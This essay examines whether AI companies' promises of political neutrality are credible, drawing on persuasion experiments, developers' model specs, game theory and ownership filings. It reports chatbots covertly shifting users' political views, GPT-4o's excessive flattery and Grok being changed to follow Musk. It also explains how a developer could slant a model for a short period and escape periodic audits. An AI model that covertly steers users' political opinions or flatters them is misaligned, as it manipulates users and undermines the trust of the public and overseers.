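# Politically active AI company owners and the credibility of promises that their models are neutral

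## What a neutrality promise is and when it can be believed

A neutrality promise is a public statement by an AI developer that its model will not favour a political side or push an agenda. Such promises matter because more than a billion people get answers from the models of a handful of companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta and xAI (Grok), and some of their questions concern parties, candidates and laws. Some of these companies' owners and executives also fund one side's campaigns. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have both given large sums to committees that support Donald Trump. Such donations do not show that anyone has tampered with a model, but they give readers reason to ask what supports the promise.

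Estimates of how many voters ask chatbots about elections depend a good deal on the poll's wording. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults, roughly 20 million people, were using chatbots for this purpose in mid-October 2026, based on a survey of 5,273 people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The September question counts intentions as well as use, so 8% is the safer estimate of actual use shortly before the vote. Some voters rely heavily on chatbots to fill in their ballots. The New Republic, retelling a New York Times report, described a Californian Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot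 to Claude, narrowed that race to two names and finished the whole ballot in half an hour.

### Whether a slanted model moves its users

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, ran the experiment most relevant to the concern about owners. They recruited 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and had each chat with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. A hidden instruction before each message gave the model a liberal slant for some participants and a conservative slant for others, while a control group got a neutral version. The researchers didn't tell participants about the slant until the end.

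In one task, people gave their opinion on an obscure subject, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), before and after discussing it with the model. In another, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise the split after the model commented. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. In the opinion task, on subjects that conservatives usually support, talking to the conservative version rather than the neutral one multiplied a Democrat's odds of a larger rightward shift by about 2.7 (the paper's logistic coefficient is 0.98, and e^0.98 ≈ 2.7).

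On subjects that liberals usually support, however, the liberal version moved people no further than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people in both parties to the left. So a model that nobody had slanted on purpose also changed opinions, which matters for assigning blame.

That study had a small sample, used a model that is now several generations old, and covered subjects on which few people hold fixed views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, with 4,088 Americans who were asked to treat the model as a discussion partner on policy. After about ten minutes, individual answers on US political questions had moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. That average counts movement in either direction, and some of it is presumably people answering the same question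 differently the second time, so it overstates the models' influence. Still, views shifted significantly more than in a control group that chatted about travel. The six models did not differ significantly in their overall effect, which is some evidence that no owner's model was, at that time and on those 65 proposals, moving its users toward positions that the others were not.

Neither experiment concerned candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that views of candidates shifted by nearly four points on a 100-point scale after a six-minute conversation with a chatbot that argued for one side. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result is weak evidence of how a slant affects users who do not know about it.

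### Where a developer can change an answer

The mix of text a model is first trained on shapes which opinions it treats as ordinary. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cites Reddit and Wikipedia as likely reasons mainstream chatbots tend to score left of centre on political quizzes.

The next stage is post-training, in which the developer shapes how the model answers, typically by rating sample answers and rewarding the preferred kind. Gab, a conservative social network, appears to have used this stage to build a right-wing chatbot called Arya. Arya scored as the most conservative of the seven chatbots that Brookings tested, but it also changed its answers to 42.5% of the questions when they were repeated and garbled some of its words.

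The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation; the hidden text that Fisher and colleagues used was a homemade version of one. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the developer decides which sites they can use. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets but still scored left of centre on both quizzes, so in that case the choice of sources changed the citations more than the conclusions.

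Finally, an app may send a question to one of several models, depending on the question's difficulty, its subject or the user's subscription. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more of them. A developer could therefore change what a user reads by switching between the two, without editing either model.

These places differ in how fast a change can take effect and in who could see it from outside. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

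| Place | How fast a change takes effect | Who outside could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, because the developer must train a new model | Hardly anyone directly, since developers seldom publish the data; researchers can compare the new model's answers with the old one's |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Testers who asked the same questions earlier and kept the answers |
| System prompt | Minutes | Any reader, if the developer publishes the prompt that is really in use; otherwise users who coax the model into repeating it |
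| Search sources | Minutes to hours | Any user who reads the citations, though the sources left out stay invisible |
| Which model answers | Minutes, and possibly for some users only | Users of the app, if it displays the model's name |

Much testing goes through the API, the interface programmers use to reach a model directly. The API often leaves out the consumer app's system prompt and its switching between models, which are two of the quickest things to change. A developer could add an instruction to the system prompt for the last week of a campaign and remove it the day after, and a researcher who tests every three months would probably never know.

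A tester who notices a change in a model's answers may still be unable to tell what caused it. Grok's answer to a question about threats to Western civilisation changed overnight after Musk complained about it. Brookings judged post-training the most likely cause, but a new system prompt could have produced the same change in its answers.

### When a promise is worth believing

Economists and political scientists call this the problem of credible commitment, meaning how someone who may later want to break a promise can get others to believe it now. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits. Its promises are worth more because it can be punished for breaking them, and few people would lend to it or sign a contract with it if they could not sue.

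Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied the idea to the English Crown in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings could borrow and then put off repayment, so lenders held back. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and had shown that it could replace a king, and government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Scholars dispute how much of this the constitution explains, and Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh argued in 2006 that Britain kept paying high interest for decades. Parliament's power to replace a king is relevant to AI companies because some of them have an owner whom nobody can dismiss.

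A promise that anyone can make without penalty and that the listener cannot check is what game theorists call cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to act on exactly that number, while the sender wants the listener to act on a number that is higher by some amount b. If b is 1/4 or more, no message carries any information. If b is smaller, the sender can convey coarse information, such as whether the number is "low" or "high". A developer that intends to tilt its model can publish the same sentence about fairness as one that does not, so the sentence alone should hardly change a reader's mind.

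For the promise to carry weight, it has to be specific enough to break. "We aim to be fair" is compatible with almost any answer. A promise of even-handedness, meaning the same quality of help and the same tone for matching requests from opposing sides, is something that a tester can catch a model failing. Somebody outside also has to be able to see the breach, and the breach has to cost the developer more than it brings in. The last two conditions fit into one inequality. Let G be the gain from tilting the model, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss if caught. A developer that keeps its promise gains and loses nothing. One that tilts can expect G − q × L. So the promise holds if

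q × L ≥ G.

As an invented example, if the gain from tilting the model is 10 and the loss if caught (L) is 100, outsiders must catch at least one breach in ten (q = 10%) to deter it. If 80 of that 100 comes from the person responsible losing their post, L falls to 20 for an owner who controls the board and so cannot be removed, and q must reach 50%. If L fell below 10, no amount of testing would be enough, because the owner would gain more from the tilt than they would lose even if they were certain to be caught. L is also lower for an owner who has voting control but only a small share of the equity, because other shareholders bear most of any fall in the company's value.

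The simple version assumes that the developer keeps the gain even after getting caught. This is realistic for an election, because exposure in December does not change a vote in November. If exposure comes early enough to wipe out the gain, the condition becomes q × L ≥ (1 − q) × G, and the required q drops to about 9% when L is 100 and to 33% when L is 20. Fast detection therefore helps most when the owner is hardest to punish.

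In practice, q depends on people who test models on purpose, because ordinary users are poor at detecting slant. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which a writing assistant offered slanted completions as they typed. In one of them, participants' attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the slant on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. Most of those who saw slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and explicit warnings did not reduce the shift. A developer determined to tilt its model would do it where testers look least, so the relevant q is the lowest one in the table above, not the average.

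Users' reactions make up part of L, and DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured one of them in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In their experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' consensus. Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who first read that ChatGPT leaned against their party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side. Since most of the persuasive effect remained, the result suggests that lost persuasion is a rather mild penalty.

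The same result shows a weakness in the deterrent, because the accusation did damage even though the researchers had not tilted the model towards either party. If a neutral developer also suffers the loss L with some probability p, through false accusations, the condition tightens to (q − p) × L ≥ G. With the first set of invented numbers and p at 5%, q has to reach 15%. Careless accusations of bias make honest promises harder to sustain, because they shrink the difference between a developer's expected loss from cheating and its expected loss from staying neutral.

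The inequality is for readers who cannot see a developer's motives and want to know whether its promise would hold even if those motives were bad. It does not show what a particular developer will do, since many people keep promises out of conviction or because their staff would revolt if they didn't.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about biased chatbots often fail to distinguish three claims: that a model is biased, that its bias favours its owner's interest, and that someone made it biased.

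To show that a model leans, a tester needs its answers to matched questions from opposing sides and a defensible definition of the political center. A black-box test, which uses only the model's answers, is enough. Most of the difficulty is in defining the center. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) points out that media ratings class many widely trusted US news outlets as left-leaning, so a leftward tilt in a system's sources may reflect the news available. The lean can also depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a test of six deployed systems, found that Grok accommodated conservative users and gave centrist answers to liberals. A tester who never states a political identity would miss this difference.

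A lean towards the owner's interest is harder to establish. The tester has to write down beforehand what the owner stands to gain, on questions where that interest differs from the way models generally lean, and then compare the owner's model with its competitors on those questions. If an owner funds Republicans, a leftward lean in the owner's model is not evidence that it favours the owner. A friendly answer about the owner's favoured policy is not evidence either if every other company's model gives the same answer.

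A model's answers alone rarely show that someone made it lean. Showing that requires dated system prompts, training instructions, internal messages or testimony. A sudden change in the answers is a good reason to look for such records, but answers can also change without anyone intending it. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project that put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily from July to November 2024. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the traits that the models associated with Biden, Harris and Trump shifted, possibly in response to the news. A tester who had looked at only one company's model that summer might have suspected its owner of causing the shift.

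Proof of interference does not show that a model leans in the owner's direction either. The New Republic notes that in a May 2025 study American raters perceived xAI's models as the second most left-leaning among eight companies, in a year when PolitiFact documented several changes that brought Grok into line with Musk's views. The inequality above concerns deliberate tilting, but a developer that never interferes can still run a model that leans. That developer has kept a promise never to tilt the model on purpose but broken a promise that the model favours no side.

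## What the developers have promised, and how much of it can be tested

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all published something about political bias, but their promises differ. Anyone can check statements about how a model answers by asking it questions, but the answers alone aren't enough to check statements about what the company intends.

### The wording

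OpenAI's promises are mostly in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) barred the model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including through selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial topics. A separate rule makes an objective point of view the default. The model should follow the best evidence on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the context without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

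Users can override this default, and so can businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the person asking may not know about this instruction. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates a further commitment never to deliberately compromise objectivity through the company's own system prompts (which it calls "system messages").

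In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and generally not volunteer political opinions. Businesses that use Claude may change these defaults. Anthropic also wrote that Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, except for harm that Claude's behaviour could cause the company.

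xAI's promises are shorter and more scattered. Fortune (2025) quoted Musk's phrase "maximally truth-seeking AI" in February 2025, and The Decoder reported a commitment to "political neutrality" as well. xAI also publishes system prompts for Grok. One of them, quoted by Techyes, instructs Grok to hold only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality".

A promise to remove "bias" means little unless the developer says which kind. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to "remove bias" and have Llama articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) questioned the premise, because Llama had given the most right-wing authoritarian answers in an earlier comparison. 404 Media objected that most research on AI bias concerns race, gender and nationality,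 while Meta's note was about left-wing politics.

Google says publicly that the Gemini app should follow the user's directions without expressing opinions of its own, unless the user wants them. In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict which election questions its chatbot answered. DeepSeek said in its 2024 technical report on the V2 model that it had filtered contentious material out of the training data, including values specific to regional cultures, and that the model scored slightly lower on tests tied to such cultures as a result.

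### Four meanings of neutral

These texts use at least four ideas of neutrality, sometimes in the same paragraph. The question of whether taxes on the wealthy should go up, which OpenAI uses as an example in the Spec, shows how these ideas differ.

Anthropic's text comes closest to requiring even-handedness. For example, an essay for a tax rise should be as good as one against it. A model can meet this standard by writing both essays well or by refusing to write either, so equal treatment is a weak guarantee of usefulness.

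Meta's "both sides" means presenting several views, which is also OpenAI's default for disputes about values. OpenAI's sample answer to the tax question lists revenue and fairness as benefits and lost investment and capital flight as costs, and gives no verdict. A strict tester could still object that the sample puts the benefits first and mostly uses "can" for them, but uses "may" and "could" for the costs.

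The plainest reading of xAI's "truth-seeking" is factual accuracy, whichever side it favours. If the best studies found that few rich people move away when their taxes rise, the model's answers would have to include that finding and give less space to the capital-flight argument. Opponents of the tax rise might call that bias. The finding would still leave open whether to raise the tax, because no study can settle whether doing so is fair.

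Google and Anthropic want their models to withhold political opinions by default. A model that never gives a verdict can still fail on the other three counts, for instance by explaining one side at twice the length and with errors. A developer could also take reticence to mean avoiding the subject altogether. OpenAI rejects this in the Spec, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic implicitly endorses the status quo.

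OpenAI also asks the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and to the evidence for it, but acceptance depends on whose opinion counts. If 65% of voters and 35% of economists favoured a tax rise, a 300-word answer could obey the rule by giving the case for it 195 words, based on voters' opinion, or 105, based on economists'.

A developer has even more freedom in deciding which category a question belongs to. Under the Spec, the model should take no stance on most moral questions but should condemn violations of fundamental human rights. Many people on both sides of the abortion dispute think it concerns a fundamental right, either the woman's or the unborn child's. The company has to classify such questions, and a slanted decision could pass for a faithful application of the Spec.

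### Which sentences a test could show false

The table sets one checkable statement from each developer beside one that outsiders could not refute with any number of questions. Several are paraphrases.

| Developer | A test of answers could show this false | A test of answers could not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model will write a critique of OpenAI when a user asks for one | OpenAI never uses system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose |
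| Anthropic | Claude helps with a critical story about Anthropic as it would with one about another company | Anthropic is open about the ways in which Claude departs from its intentions |
| xAI | Grok does not adopt Musk's public statements as its own opinions | Grok is "maximally truth-seeking" |
| Meta | Llama can articulate both sides of a contentious issue | Meta's goal is to remove bias |
| Google | Gemini gives no political opinion of its own unless the user wants one | Google restricted election questions out of caution |
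| DeepSeek | V2 scores slightly lower on tests tied to a regional culture | DeepSeek filtered contentious values out of the training data |

The statements in the middle column differ in how much testing they need. One flat refusal to criticise OpenAI would show a breach of the Spec, which gives almost exactly that as an example of a violation. Anthropic's default on opinions contains the word "generally", so a tester would need many conversations to show a breach and would have to decide how many exceptions the word allows.

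Meta's note on Llama 4 included figures, which is unusual for a promise of this kind. Meta reported that the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that the share of unequal refusals was below 1%. The note did not include the questions, so outsiders could run a similar test but couldn't repeat Meta's. The refusal rate also doesn't measure the slant of the answers the model does give.

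OpenAI's rule against agendas has a gap that matters for politically active owners, because it only forbids the model to pursue an agenda "of its own". A model that followed a slanted instruction from OpenAI's management would arguably have no agenda of its own. The commitment on system messages does cover that case, but only for intentional acts and only in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. The Spec's commitments for those products also exempt customisation that relates to legal compliance, so a government might be able to change political answers by law without OpenAI breaking its commitments.

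OpenAI's promises cover post-training less explicitly. The company says that its public Spec may omit details but is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends, which would rule out a secret aim to favour one party. Internal documents could disprove that statement, but a black-box test could not. OpenAI is fairly candid about this kind of limit, and lists its commitment on system messages among those that go beyond directly measurable behaviour.

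Both OpenAI and Anthropic leave some room for their own interests. One of the three goals at the start of the Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this opening should help resolve ambiguity in the rest of the text, though it does not mean the opening as a direct instruction to the model. Under the Spec, the model should also consider the plausible goals of OpenAI, users and others when it interprets instructions. It should bear in mind OpenAI's broader goal of benefiting humanity, but not act on that goal unprompted. These passages could support a more protective answer to an unclear question about OpenAI. But a rule that nobody can override bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal.

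Anthropic's exception covers legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behaviour could cause the company. Suppose a journalist wants help with an article about a safety failure at Anthropic. Accurate reporting might well damage the company's reputation, but Anthropic wants Claude to help as it would with a story about anyone else. If Claude invented an accusation, however, its own conduct would cause the harm. In less clear cases, a guarded answer might reflect caution about an unproven claim or bias in Anthropic's favour, and the journalist can't tell which from one conversation. Giving Claude matching requests about several companies would show whether it is equally careful about all of them.

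Anthropic has also warned that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI has a similar warning about the Spec. These warnings are honest, but they give a developer an excuse for any single bad answer. One such excuse is that training has yet to catch up with the Spec. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, so a failure that lasts for a year is hard to excuse this way. OpenAI's other reasons for failures, such as unusual questions that training never covered, have no time limit.

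Specific published rules still make it possible to show that a developer has broken them. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its Model Spec discourages this behaviour and traced it partly to a training signal based on users' ratings. The model's answers were enough to show the breach, without proof of what OpenAI intended.

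### How the promises have changed

The first Model Spec, which OpenAI published in May 2024, contained two defaults relevant to politics. The model should assume an objective point of view and not try to change anyone's mind.

In January 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had removed a call for models to be "politically unbiased by default" from its "economic blueprint", a policy paper on AI in the United States. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was streamlining the paper and that other documents, including the Model Spec, already covered objectivity. The deletion is weak evidence of a retreat, because the policy paper never governed how OpenAI trained its models. A month later OpenAI released a new version of the Spec that warned against steering users with an agenda. This wording is narrower than the deleted phrase because it does not cover unintended bias. In an October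 2025 post about its own tests, OpenAI again wrote that ChatGPT should not have political bias in any direction.

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec no longer had the default against changing minds. In one example, a user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the model to change their mind. The model should make the case for taxes, and OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model replies that it isn't there to convince anyone. The rule now prohibits persuasion that the user didn't ask for. This suits users who want an argument but makes testing slightly harder, because a one-sided answer breaks the rule only if the user didn't request it.

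OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the smaller revisions. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI placed the rules that nobody may override above its own system messages; until then both had the same authority. It also added the section that bars the model from pursuing extra goals such as revenue. Objectivity remained a default below both, so OpenAI has the authority to override it in ChatGPT but has committed not to. The changes of October and December 2025 mostly concerned mental health and teenagers. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which many loaded political questions contain.

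The largest recent revision came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it would organise the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. 林 (2026) reported in a Taiwanese news article, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, that objectivity remained a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. Testers can check this by mentioning a political identity in one conversation, leaving it out of another and comparing the answers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and therefore don't show what OpenAI wants in hard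 cases.

Claude's first public constitution, from May 2023, was a list of principles that Anthropic collected from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It mentioned politics mainly as one of several grounds on which the model should not discriminate. The January 2026 text added the default of even-handedness and the passage on Anthropic's interests, which give testers much more to check. Anthropic wrote that text primarily for Claude, while OpenAI describes humans as the main audience for its Spec, which has many more sample answers that an outsider can use as a standard. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* begins with how and when Anthropic will amend the constitution, which is a fair place to start because each company can rewrite its own text without anyone else's consent.

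xAI changed its wording fastest. In about May 2025, Grok's system prompt warned it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. By 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported, the prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. The first version asks for doubt about the media, while the second assumes the conclusion. A few days later xAI added that Grok should not automatically form its preferences from its developers' public statements, Musk's in particular. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), the prompt described doing so as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and mentioned a coming fix to the model itself. Of all the promises here, this one bears most directly on an owner's influence, and a tester can check it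 with questions on which Musk's view is well known and unusual. But xAI made it in a system prompt, which the company can replace within minutes.

### Whether any model could keep a promise of neutrality

Jillian Fisher, who led the experiment with slanted chatbots described earlier, argued with another group of colleagues that full neutrality is impossible. Their paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), defines neutrality as the absence of bias. People disagree about what counts as bias, so no answer will look neutral to everyone. Bias also enters through the training data, the algorithms and the way users phrase their questions, and a developer can't remove it from all of these. They also argue that complete neutrality isn't always desirable.

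In *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975), the philosopher Alan Montefiore imagined two children who each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, but if he helps the younger one until the two are evenly matched, he has intervened for one side. A chatbot that declines to discuss a ballot measure is in a similar position, since its silence may help whichever campaign has more money for advertising.

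Fisher and her colleagues borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposed eight ways developers can still approximate it. Some apply to single answers, such as refusing or setting out a range of reasonable views. Others apply to the whole system. Under "uniform neutrality" a model gives balanced answers whatever slant the question has, while under "reflective neutrality" it follows the user's slant, for all sides alike. No model can do both for the same question, so a developer has to choose one and say which. OpenAI's rule against guessing a user's preferences is close to the uniform kind. Another approach is to have many different models available, so that no single one has to be neutral.

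Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), Thilo Hagendorff argues that a model successfully trained this way must lean left. Hagendorff's reasoning is that avoiding harm, including everyone and treating people fairly agree with progressive morality, that honesty requires respect for empirical evidence, and that right-wing ideologies often conflict with these aims. On this view, researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

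Hagendorff's case depends largely on whether concern for harm and fairness is left-wing. Research on moral foundations by Jonathan Haidt and others gives his argument some support. In their surveys, liberals based their moral judgements mainly on harm and fairness, while conservatives gave similar weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Training that rewards only concern for harm and fairness would leave out much of what conservatives care about. But conservatives also care about harm, and see it in crime, abortion and illegal immigration. The training goal leaves the people who write the guidelines and rate the sample answers to decide whose harms count, and a developer could choose different people.

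"Inevitable" also seems too strong, because models answer differently when they get different instructions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers. This is evidence about perceived slant, not about everything a model has absorbed in training. Still, readers see only the answers, and the researchers changed those without making the models obviously less honest or harmless.

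Even if Hagendorff is right that a political lean is inevitable, that would not excuse a promise of neutrality. A company that believed its methods must produce a lean could say so and promise something narrower, such as helping both sides equally with campaign speeches.

The same reply works against the general impossibility argument. A developer doesn't have to satisfy every definition of neutrality, only the one it has announced. It could publish 500 pairs of matching requests, have raters from both parties score the answers from 0 to 100, and promise that the average gap between the two sides will stay below 3 points. A gap of 8 would break that promise, even if philosophers never agreed on what neutrality is. The developer might still pick a test its model passes easily, for example by promising equal refusal rates while slanting the answers, so readers have to judge the standard as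 well as the score. None of the six developers' texts quoted above sets such a threshold.

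## Who controls each developer and what they spend on politics

An owner's power over a model comes from their votes in the company, which can be far out of proportion to the share of it they own. American companies that sell stock to the public disclose both figures in the prospectus for the sale, and then in a proxy statement sent to shareholders before each annual meeting. These filings also show who elects and removes the directors and who can dismiss the chief executive. Those powers matter because an engineer who objects to an order to slant a model can only appeal to someone with power over the person who gave it.

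### Musk's control of SpaceX

Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares in June, so Grok now belongs to a public company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities its charter permits.

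Leaving aside options he had not exercised, Musk was to hold about 0.85 billion of the 7.38 billion Class A shares after the listing, and 5.22 billion of the 5.70 billion Class B shares. His shares of the votes and of the equity follow from these counts:

votes: (0.85 + 10 × 5.22) / (7.38 + 10 × 5.70) ≈ 82.4%

equity: (0.85 + 5.22) / (7.38 + 5.70) ≈ 46.4%

SpaceX then announced that the banks that ran the sale had used their full option to buy extra Class A shares. That lowers Musk's share of the votes to 82.3%. He had 85.1% before the listing, according to *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors. The letter also puts his share after the listing at 88.4%, but that figure doesn't match the share counts in the prospectus.

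Musk would keep control even if he sold most of his stake. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B shares exist. Other people hold about 0.48 billion Class B shares, and any that Musk sells become Class A. He could therefore choose most of the board while keeping only slightly more than 0.48 billion Class B shares, which is less than 4% of the company. He has agreed not to sell any shares for about a year after the listing. The Council asked SpaceX to let the extra votes expire within seven years, but the June prospectus set no time limit.

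Only a majority of Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or board member. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which investors pointed out that he could lose these posts only by voting against himself.

Shareholders who think Musk has harmed the company will also find it hard to sue. Under SpaceX's bylaws, they need 3% of the shares to bring a case on the company's behalf. At the expected offer price of $135, that stake is worth about $53 billion, though several investors can pool their holdings. Anyone who wants to put a proposal to a shareholder vote has to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold under 18% combined, so nobody can meet this condition without soliciting him. By Schelling's reasoning, being this hard to sue makes the company's promises less credible, including any about Grok.

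The price of his SpaceX shares could still restrain Musk. At $135 a share, his stake was worth about $820 billion, so a 1% fall would cost him $8.2 billion. But investors value SpaceX mostly for its rockets, satellites and data centres, so a scandal about Grok's political answers might hardly move the price.

### The other developers

The table compares the five other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had not published prospectuses by early 2026, so their entries are based on the company disclosures and Chinese business records available at that time.

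| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | What could stop an order to tilt the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | The board, but Zuckerberg is chief executive and chooses the directors | Nobody inside the company, if the order comes from Zuckerberg |
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% of the votes between them | The board | A founder acting alone could lose a vote to the other founder and outside shareholders |
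| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The board | Directors who learn of the order and are willing to confront management |
| Anthropic | A trust elects a majority, and shareholders elect the rest | The board | Directors whose seats depend on trustees without a financial stake |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, with about 84% of the shares in 2025 | Liang, who runs the company himself | Nobody inside the company, but the Chinese government can overrule Liang |

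The figure for Zuckerberg comes from a shareholder's proposal in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Another resolution, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, puts his share of the votes above 61%. He owns about 13% of the equity. If a scandal cut Meta's value by $10 billion, Zuckerberg would lose about $1.3 billion, while Musk would lose $4.6 billion from the same fall at SpaceX. Shareholders have asked Meta to move to one vote per share, and in 2026 the board again recommended voting against the change.

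Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. Together they can elect the whole board, but neither controls the company alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1% of the votes, so the board could dismiss him if he ordered a change in Gemini's political answers. The board would be a weaker check on a change that Page and Brin both wanted.

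When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held only about 26% of the equity in the company that builds ChatGPT, but it can appoint and remove that company's directors. Altman had no votes that could block his dismissal. Almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves, which weakened what was formally a strong check.

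OpenAI's board has used its power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A chief executive with the staff's support can evidently keep his job without owning voting shares, but the same staff could oppose an executive who ordered them to favour a political party.

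Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic has disclosed, however, that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the other founders therefore answer to someone else, but the trustees' independence partly depends on shareholders not using this power. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic confidentially filed a prospectus at the start of June. Once public, such a filing would let outsiders check how large the shareholder majority has to be.

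OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This status gives users little protection because, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the purpose, and a company can give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

Liang owns most of DeepSeek and co-founded the hedge fund that financed it. No outside shareholder could stop him from changing the model, but he is less free to do so than Musk or Zuckerberg. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", which leaves little room for Liang's own politics in the model's answers.

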